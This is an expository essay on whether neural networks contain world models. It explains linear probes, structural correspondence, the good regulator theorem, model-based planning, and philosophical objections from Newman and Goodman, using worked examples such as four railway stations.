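# Structural representation and the claim that neural networks contain world models

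## What does it mean to say that a network contains a model of something?

A model, in the ordinary sense, is something that people use in place of something else because the two share a structure. A traveller can plan a route on a map because points close together on the paper stand for places close together on the ground. Some philosophers hold that minds contain states whose relations to one another mirror relations in the world, and that animals and people succeed by relying on this match. They call such states structural representations. In the 2020s a related claim became common in research on artificial neural networks. Researchers examined networks that had learned only from sequences, such as lists of board-game moves or ordinary text, and recovered board positions, geographic coordinates and dates from the numbers inside the networks. Some concluded that these networks contain "world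 models". Others think the same numbers are a compressed record of statistics in the training data. To decide between these views, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured and what would count as a model.

### Sequence models, layers and activations

A sequence model is a program that takes a series of items and gives a probability to each item that could come next. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are sequence models whose items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To write a longer text, the program adds a likely token and runs again on the longer sequence. Researchers have also trained sequence models on items other than words, such as game moves and the turns of taxi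 rides.

Most of these programs are neural networks, which turn input into output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Each token first becomes a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer uses the lists it receives to compute a new list for every position in the sequence. In a transformer, the dominant design, the new list at one position can draw on other positions, so the list at "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can carry information about the class. The numbers at a given layer and position are the network's activations there. The network's weights are the numbers that govern the arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples to improve the network's predictions. The network computes new activations for each input, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

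The training task does not determine what the activations encode. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that a network was trained to predict tokens, that it can do nothing else. A network might predict well by storing common phrases, or by tracking the situation a text describes. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas gives an example in his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), where the texts are instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Such instructions never include emptying a beaker that is already empty, so tracking the beakers' contents would help a network predict the next instruction.

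### Probes, R squared and interventions

To find out whether activations carry information of this sort, researchers use a probe, a small function that they train to predict some property from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of coefficients, $b$ the constant and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. Researchers run the network on many inputs whose right answers they know, fit $w$ and $b$ on some of them, and test the probe on the rest. If it predicts well on those, the property is decodable.

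The probe should be simple. As Andreas explains, a large network used as the probe could learn to work out the answer itself, and we would then learn little from its success about the network under study. Probe scores should also be compared with a baseline. Probes on language models from around 2019 recovered the exact state of about 75% of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes already gives the right state for 63%.

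For quantities such as latitude or a year, the usual score is R squared, written $R^2$. It compares the probe's errors with the errors of someone who ignores the activations and always guesses the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting $\bar{y}$ scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

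A network may not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the simplest such case, in which one part of a layer carries the information and everything downstream depends only on the other part. The usual check is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs. The paper's example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that activation at one value, and positive text when they fixed it at another. The activation therefore affected the output, but only one aspect of it, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

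### Structural correspondence: four stations on a line

The philosophical accounts ask for more than a decodable property, because they concern relations. A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to items in a domain that preserves a relation. To state this exactly, let $V$ be a relation among the states, $H$ a relation among the items, and $f$ the mapping. There is a structural correspondence when, for every pair of states $a$ and $b$,

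$$V(a,b) \text{ holds if and only if } H(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds.}$$

Some authors call this "structural similarity" or "second-order resemblance." The relations among the states have to match the relations among the items, but the states themselves don't have to look like the items.

Suppose a small network processes the names of four stations on a railway line, and one of its activations takes a different value for each name.

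| Station | Distance from the depot | Activation | Activation after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 km | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Birch | 2 km | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 3 km | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dale | 4 km | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Let $f$ map each value to the station whose name produces it. In the middle column, the relation "is smaller than" among the values matches the relation "comes earlier on the line" among the stations for all six pairs, so there is a structural correspondence. A linear probe that multiplies the activation by 5 gives every distance exactly, so $R^2$ is 1.

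If we intervene to swap the values for Birch and Cedar, five of the six pairs are still in the right order and one is reversed. The same probe now puts Birch at 3 km and Cedar at 2 km. The squared errors add up to 2, against 5 for always guessing the average of 2.5 km, so $R^2$ falls to 0.6. The score can also fall while the order stays perfect. With the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the gaps no longer match the distances, and the same probe scores only 0.7. A claim of structural correspondence is therefore always about a particular relation, and a probe's score is an indirect guide to whether that relation holds.

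Philosophers describe such a case with three terms. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here the activation values in their order. The target is the thing the vehicle stands for on an occasion, here the railway line. The content is the claim the vehicle carries about the target, for instance that Birch comes before Cedar. After the swap, the target is still the railway line, but the content now includes the false claim that Cedar comes before Birch. This possibility of error is a large part of what people mean when they call something a representation.

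All of this assumes that the values represent the line, but the table cannot show that they do. Artiga (2026), a philosopher who doubts that the notion can do what its defenders want, defines a structural representation roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between vehicles and a target domain to accomplish a task. Suppose the network's task is to answer which of two stations comes first. If it answers by comparing the two values, the swap will make it fail on Birch and Cedar. If it has instead stored an answer for every pair of names, and no later step compares the values, the swap will change nothing. The correspondence is equally good in both networks, but only the one that compares values uses it, as the definition requires.

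### Four uses of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean several things, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no definition that everyone accepts. Much of the confusion comes from researchers citing evidence for one kind of world model as evidence for another.

In research on the internals of neural networks, "world model" usually means a map of current states. Li and colleagues imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. By their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. The best-known experiments concern this kind of model, including the one on Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A good probe result supports the claim that the network encodes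 the current state, and an intervention can support the further claim that this information affects its output. Neither shows that the network can work out what would happen next. Andreas illustrates this limit with a printed map of the solar system, which shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but not where the planets will be in three weeks.

A simulator can answer that sort of question because it covers how states change. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the standard formal version, built around a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. For the vacuum cleaner, the function would take "by the door" and "forward half a metre" and return a new position. Andreas places an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, between the map and the full simulator. Turning the crank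 moves the planets forward in time, but nobody can use the orrery to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. Evidence for a simulator supports claims about foresight, including foresight about actions nobody has tried, but it does not establish that the system plans. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which describes what would follow from an action, from the planner, which uses that model to choose an action.

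A network can also satisfy the formal definition trivially. *From Tokens to States* shows that every standard language model fits it if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The "world" here is the text itself, so the result doesn't show whether the network models anything the text is about.

Engineers who build planning systems often use "world model" to mean a separate component. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network in 2018 to predict how an environment would develop, so that an agent could practise inside the predictions. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the development from that work to later systems such as Dreamer, which learned how to act entirely from imagined experience, and then to programs that generate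 whole interactive scenes. The designers of these systems decide where the model sits and what it learns from, so nobody has to search for it. Saying that such a system contains a world model means that it was designed with a part for prediction, and anyone can measure how well that part predicts. Li and colleagues note that whether the part contains a map in its own activations is a separate question. People apply the label even more loosely to video generators. World Labs, which builds such systems, warns in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

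Finally, some researchers look only at behaviour, and say a system has a world model when its outputs are all consistent with one underlying state of the world. A team from Harvard and MIT trained a network that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Quanta Magazine reported that the network's performance collapsed when the team closed 1% of the streets at random, which is hard to explain if the network had a single consistent street map. Tests like this support claims about how coherent and robust a system is, and they can expose a failure that a probe would miss. Passing them is weaker evidence about the system's internal structure. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses, and that few people would call the table a model of the game.

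### The dispute over language models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asserts that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind it. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and contrasts his view with those of Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from memorised text. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds standalone world models of the physical world, and Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still regards language models as useful but a dead end on the way to real intelligence. Gary Marcus also doubts that language models contain world models, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers asked agreed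 that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Others take intermediate positions. Andreas (2024) placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the evidence mostly shows world models in a weak sense, in which the state of the world is decodable, and that a coherent model that the network uses appears where the training data cover a domain densely enough. The dispute is partly about words, since LeCun's complaint concerns simulators of the physical world and most probing results concern maps.

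Once the terms are clear, a question about evidence remains, which the stations can illustrate. Suppose the network learned from recordings of train announcements, in which Ash always comes next to Birch, and Birch next to Cedar. Someone could rebuild the order of the line just by counting how often each pair of names occurs side by side, without knowing that the names belong to stations. Such a count is a summary statistic, a quantity computed from the data that may correlate with a fact about the world. The four activation values might be just a condensed form of these counts.

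Li and colleagues argue that real text is like this. Tables of which words occur together already contain, once compressed, a rough linear picture of some geography, so recovering the coordinates of cities from a language model's activations does not yet show that the network built a map. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it straight from the input. This control is sensible but solves only part of the problem, because everything in a trained network comes from its data in one way or another. The order of the four values could come from counts and still serve as the network's stand-in for the line, if later steps relied on that order and produced mistakes wherever it differed from the real one. The question for each finding is therefore whether the structure inside the network stands in for a domain or is a summary statistic that happens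 to correlate with it.

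## Where does the idea of an internal model come from?

In 1943, long before anyone could look for a model inside a neural network, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik set out the idea of a model inside the head. Two researchers later tried to prove that anything good at controlling a system has to model it. Engineers now build machines that work much as Craik thought brains do.

### Craik's small-scale model

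Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the power of thought to predict events. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will carry a train without building it first, and Craik describes this in three steps. The engineer first translates the situation into symbols, such as numbers for the span and the load, then derives other symbols from these by calculation or reasoning. Finally, the engineer translates the result back into the world, by building the bridge to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true. The answer is similar to the one a real trial would have given, but getting it doesn't require risking a bridge.

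Machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely followed the water level at a given place. For Craik, a model is any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. This is close to what philosophers now call a structural correspondence, though Craik's examples are mostly simulators rather than maps, because the matching relations hold between successive stages of a process. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates.

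A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. Shipbuilders, for example, used a model in a tank to help design the liner Queen Mary. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives, choose the best and prepare for dangers before they arrive. Craik admitted that there was little evidence for this from anatomy and physiology. He also noticed that natural processes often parallel each other without anything using the parallel. For example, a pool empties in much the same way as a cat's electrified fur loses its charge.

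The American psychologist Edward Tolman soon offered evidence from behaviour. In an experiment published in 1946, he and his colleagues taught rats a path to food, then blocked it and opened an array of new paths. The rats took path 6, which pointed towards the food. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats with something like a map should have made this choice, whereas rats that had learned only which movements brought food should have taken path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old path. In 1948 Tolman called such maps "cognitive maps".

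Later results were less clear-cut. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review of experiments with this maze, reports that findings on cognitive maps have never been simple and that some researchers argued in 1996 for abandoning the notion. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that reading the 1948 article as an early theory of mental representation badly distorts it. Neuroscientists have since found place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, but Tolman's only evidence was the rats' choices of path, which can fit the hypothesis of a map without showing what in the rat produced them.

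### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to replace Craik's hypothesis with a proof. They concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must form models of its environment.

Their setup has three variables. The system is in some state $S$, the regulator gives a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. For a thermostat, $S$ might be the temperature outside, $R$ the heating level and $Z$ the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

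$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more scattered. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that always holds a room at 350°F, which is optimal by this standard.

The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. The 2024 explainer illustrates the proof with a system that has three equally likely states. In the first state, the regulator tosses a coin between two responses, one leading to outcome $z_1$ and the other to $z_3$. In the other two states, the outcome is always $z_1$. So $z_1$ occurs five times in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always picks the response that leads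 to $z_1$, the entropy falls to zero. A regulator that lets one state lead to two different outcomes can always lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such randomising unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one response for each state.

This is a sound result about entropy, but it has little to do with models. As the explainer points out, the function $h$ can give the same response to every state. Any deterministic program that receives the state also has the property, even if it regulates badly. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so it doesn't need to reconstruct anything about it.

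Trained networks rarely meet the theorem's premises. They usually receive only partial evidence, such as text or camera images, their performance is seldom optimal, and ordinary training doesn't remove every unnecessary complication. Li and colleagues consider the premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Even if a network met them, the theorem would show only that it gives a fixed response to each state, not what its activations encode.

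Wentworth proves a stronger result by changing the problem. In his version, information arrives in two batches, and the regulator must decide what to keep from the first before the second reveals which problem it has to solve. An optimal regulator keeps no more information than it needs. The possible problems are also varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's state would call for different choices in at least one of them. The regulator must then store exactly the information in those probabilities, in some form. Real networks are neither perfectly optimal nor perfectly economical, so this theorem doesn't strictly apply to them either. But it makes it plausible that a system might form an internal model because it has limited memory and faces many possible tasks.

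### Planning with a learned model

Engineers can also just build the model in. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns how its environment responds to actions and uses what it has learned to choose among them. A typical version has three steps:

1. From experience, the program learns a transition model, which is an estimate of the environment's transition function, and usually a second function that predicts the reward.
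2. Starting from the current state, it simulates a series of actions. The transition model supplies each new state, and the program adds up the predicted rewards. Such a simulated run is a rollout.
3. It compares the rollouts, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happens, and starts again.

In the simplest case, the transition model is a table of counts. If a robot has pushed a certain door ten times and the door opened seven times, the model gives pushing a 70% chance of success. This number is a summary statistic of the robot's experience, but it also stands in for the door when the robot plans. If it is badly wrong, the robot will choose bad routes.

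Programs differ in when they use the model. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a family of programs that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. On a navigation task, one Dyna program learned by trial and error while also building its model and planning routes with it. A later summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, states that the models are often incorrect and that no planning occurs between perception and action. Planning changes beforehand how the program will respond to a situation. Deleting the model would therefore not change the program's next action, but the program could no longer improve through simulated practice. A test conducted only at the moment of action would not detect the model's earlier contribution.

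Dyna's successors replaced small tables with neural networks. The survey *World Models* traces the modern use of the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. He and David Ha revived the idea in "World Models" (2018), in which an agent practised inside a network's predictions. Their networks learned compressed descriptions of how an environment looks and how it changes over time, without labels from people. In a learned simulator, each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so small errors grow over a long rollout. The survey lists this well-known weakness among the field's persistent problems.

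### MuZero and value equivalence

One response is to predict less. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans without access to the rules. It turns what it observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A learned function takes a hidden state and a possible move and gives the next hidden state, so the program can search many moves ahead without predicting what the board or screen will look like. *World Models* reports that MuZero exceeded human performance in several difficult domains.

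Training adjusts these hidden states only to improve predictions of the reward, the value (the total reward to expect from there on) and the policy (how likely the program should be to choose each action). It does not require the hidden states to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the general idea the value equivalence principle. To judge an action $a$ in a state $s$, a planner calculates

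$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $p$ the probability of each next state $s'$, and $v$ the value of being there. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same results in this calculation for every policy and value function in the set.

Suppose a door leads the robot to a left or a right room with equal probability, each room has a value of 10, and going through the door brings no immediate reward. The true model and a model that always predicts the left room both give the door a value of 10. The second model is wrong about where the robot will end up, but the error does no harm while both rooms are equally valuable. If the robot's task changes and the right room becomes worthless, the door's true value falls to 5, but the faulty model still gives 10.

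A useful model needs to mirror only the part of a domain that matters for the task. Zhu (2026) makes the same point about models in general in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. This makes a failed probe of a trained network hard to interpret. If researchers could not decode every piece from MuZero's hidden state, the program might still have a good model of what matters for winning. The principle also makes it easy to claim too much, because a state can predict future reward without encoding much about what produces it.

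### Models recovered from behaviour

By 2026 it had become harder to separate the model from the rest of the system. Some developers still train separate simulators, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 for robotic planning and DeepMind's Genie for interactive environments. Others build what Zhu calls world-action models, which jointly learn to predict the world and choose actions, often with shared internal states. Zhu also observes that predicting text can train a language model in both skills, because text describes events, actions and their consequences. He writes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

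In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of that last claim. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

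The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. For the door that opens 70% of the time, the agent's goal is to push it ten times and satisfy either of two conditions: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one condition. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" a 35% chance, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches to "at most 7". An observer who sees only the choices can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability is about 0.7.

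Less reliable agents switch less cleanly, and the theorem limits the resulting error. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore encode the environment more accurately, although their relative error on rare transitions may still be large. The result does not hold for agents that are good only at goals one step away. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

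They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. It also proves that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

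These results concern how states change under actions, so they go further than most probing studies. But they establish only that an observer can work out a model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

Some researchers think that claims about a system's internal model always involve an observer. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever an agent can keep itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how they explain simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. They regard the model as part of a stance that an observer may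 choose to take, though the stance depends on real patterns in the agent. Structural accounts require more than a possible interpretation, because the system itself must rely on the match between its internal structure and what it represents.

Two agents at the door show the difference. The first stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the odds for any $r$. The second looks up its choice in eleven separate rules, one for each $r$ from 0 to 10. They make the same choices, so the method of Richens and colleagues recovers the same probability from both. If we change the first agent's stored number to 0.4, it will switch at 4 instead of 7, and its choices for $r = 4$, 5 and 6 will all change. The second agent has no such number, and changing one of its rules changes only the choice for that $r$.

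The second agent isn't a realistic way to handle every goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store a separate rule for each. A network that does well across a wide range of goals must use something more compact, and one plausible candidate is a set of transition probabilities that it consults. This is a good reason to expect internal models in very general agents, but it depends on a limit on memory. Wentworth's theorem assumes such a limit, while the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not. Their proof also requires competence only at a set of simple goals small enough to fit in a table.

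## Why is a match in structure not enough?

The two agents at the door made identical choices, but only one of them used a stored probability. Checking only whether some structure inside a system matches the domain, and ignoring what the system uses, is not enough because such matches are very easy to find. Anyone who can choose the internal relation after seeing the domain can find a perfect structural correspondence almost anywhere, even among the objects in a kitchen drawer.

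### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. He illustrates structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group. This is informative because we know which relations match, namely being acquainted and being joined by a line. If we were told only that *some* relation among the people has this structure, we would learn nothing except how many people there are.

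The proof is a simple construction. Take a domain with a relation $H$, take any other collection with the same number of members, and pair them off in any way at all with a one-to-one map $f$. Then define a relation $V$ on the collection by carrying $H$ back through the map:

$$V = \{(a,b) : H(f(a), f(b))\}$$

This relation is a structural correspondence because we defined it to be one. A larger collection also works, since we can pick as many members as we need and ignore the rest.

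For example, let the domain be the four stations, $H$ be "comes earlier on the line", and the collection be four objects from a drawer.

| Object | Station under $f$ | Objects to which $V$ relates it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Ash | spoon, button, coin |
| Spoon | Birch | button, coin |
| Button | Cedar | coin |
| Coin | Dale | none |

The match is perfect for all six pairs. There are 24 ways to pair four objects with four stations, and each gives a relation that matches just as well.

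Newman considered the objection that $V$ is only a list of pairs and not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he argued that banning such relations would not help. In his example, a structure links an object named $a$ to each of three others, named $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and makes no other links. The relation "named by letters of different alphabets" produces exactly this structure, and it is trivial but not fictitious. To exclude it, Russell would have needed a way to tell important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no possible criterion for doing so when all we know about a relation is which pairs it links. He concluded that a statement about structure matters only if it concerns a definite relation that we have already specified.

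### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar complaint about resemblance in an essay from the early 1970s, which has appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Any two things share some property, so calling them similar is uninformative without saying how. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if every class of objects counts as a property, every pair in a universe of $n$ objects shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* discusses a related theorem by Satosi Watanabe, which seems to imply, absurdly, that all pairs of things are equally alike.

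Goodman thought that context determines which similarities matter. At an airport, a pilot compares suitcases by weight, and a passenger compares them by owner and destination. But once we say that two suitcases weigh the same, calling them similar adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he applied this to pictures too. He accepted that pictures resemble their subjects, but held that the system of symbols in use determines which resemblances matter.

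Representation has a direction, but resemblance does not. If one thing resembles another, the second resembles the first, and everything resembles itself. Yet a girl is not a picture of her twin sister, as Goodman remarks. One-to-one structural correspondences also hold in both directions. The probe for the four stations multiplied each activation by 5 to get a distance, and dividing the distance by 5 gives the activation back. If the correspondence were enough for representation, the railway line would also represent the network.

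Some philosophers have responded by using mappings that need not work in both directions, such as one that matches a small structure to part of a larger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, this removes the symmetry in many cases, but each structure still maps to itself, so everything would still represent itself.

### How a probe can fit anything

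Probing gives Newman's objection a practical form. Suppose researchers run a language model on the names of 500 cities and record 4,096 activations for each. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one row for each city, and let $y$ be the list of latitudes. A perfect linear probe is a list of coefficients $w$ for which

$$Xw = y$$

This is a system of 500 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some row of $X$ is a weighted sum of other rows, which is unlikely for 500 different cities, the system has a solution for *every* possible $y$. One solution is $w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, and the full set of solutions is 3,596-dimensional. The probe will therefore reach an $R^2$ of 1 on the true latitudes, but also if the researchers shuffle the latitudes, so that Oslo gets Nairobi's, or replace them with telephone numbers. Although the probe is only a weighted sum, it can fit any 500 values because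 its 4,096 weights are chosen after seeing them.

The first safeguard is to test the probe on held-out cities, here by fitting it on 400 and testing it on 100. If the latitudes are shuffled, the first 400 give no information about the rest, and the expected $R^2$ on the test cities is about 0 or lower. For example, if the predictions are unrelated to the true latitudes and vary half as widely around the average, their squared error is about 1.25 times that of always guessing the average, so $R^2$ is about −0.25. A high score on new cities therefore shows that the probe has found something in the activations that generalises.

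A probe that accurately predicts the latitudes of cities may not have found a map in the network. Suppose that 90% of the variation in latitude is between countries and 10% is within them. A probe that detects a city's country and predicts that country's average latitude will have an R² of about 0.9 on new cities, even though it predicts the same latitude for Marseille and Lille. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on countries excluded from its training data.

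The same word can also appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for probes that predict parts of speech. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 tags such as "singular noun". For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

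A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A probe that was itself a small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its score on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison also helped to separate trained from untrained networks. Linear probes scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but their selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Probes on the untrained network apparently relied more on recognising individual words.

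Random labels are less useful for the 500 cities, because they add little to a held-out test in which every city is new. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words in its training data, so even a very powerful probe will fail on the random labels of new cities. The control matters when each city appears in many sentences and researchers split the data by sentence, because the probe can then memorise Oslo's label from one sentence and reuse it in another.

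Researchers have also questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks remain a standard baseline, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, cautions that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe relied on the property of interest or on something else.

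Another safeguard is to limit the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the middle layer of their neural probe reduced its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but left its accuracy on real tags at 97.2%. For the cities, researchers could compress the 4,096 activations to 50 numbers. A linear probe fitted to shuffled latitudes for all 500 cities would then have an expected $R^2$ of only 50/499, or about 0.10, even on its own training data. But a limited probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Hewitt and Liang suspected this with grammatical structure, where their neural probes remained more accurate than simpler ones.

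Together these safeguards make it very unlikely that a good score is an artefact of the probe. But the network may still not use what the probe found, and the probe may have found only a summary statistic, such as the word counts that Li and colleagues describe. Researchers can check for the second problem by probing simple word vectors built from such counts.

### Restricting the relations or the map

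One answer to Newman is to allow only natural or physical relations among the vehicles. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* draws on David Lewis's distinction between abundant properties, of which there is one for every class of things, and sparse properties, which make things alike. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them similar. We are also better placed than Russell was, because we can inspect a network and specify a relation such as "has a smaller activation than" before looking for a match.

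This restriction excludes the arbitrary list of pairs from the drawer. But the four objects presumably differ in weight, which is a physical property. One of the 24 maps sends the lightest object to Ash, the next lightest to Birch and so on, so "is lighter than" perfectly matches "comes earlier on the line". Restricting the relation achieves little if we can still choose any map.

We could therefore require a simple map as well, or one fixed in advance. In the station example, we assigned each activation value to the station whose name produced it, so whether the order matched was a matter of fact. This requirement is an improvement, and good probing studies rely on it. But simplicity is hard to define, because even a weighted sum with enough weights can fit anything.

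Even a natural relation and a simple map aren't enough for representation. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The relations among the grains are spatial and the map from the trail to Churchill's outline is simple, but the ant has not produced a picture of him. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea that is closer to a neural network. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to match some relation among things in the environment. The shades would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

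### Requiring use

Most structural theorists conclude that the system must use the correspondence. Williams finds broad agreement that the system must exploit it in a way that explains its success at some task, though accounts of exploitation differ in detail. This requirement rules out the drawer and the coloured neurons as representations, since nothing relies on those relations. It also explains why stations don't represent the network, because they don't rely on it, whereas a network may rely on its activations to answer questions about stations.

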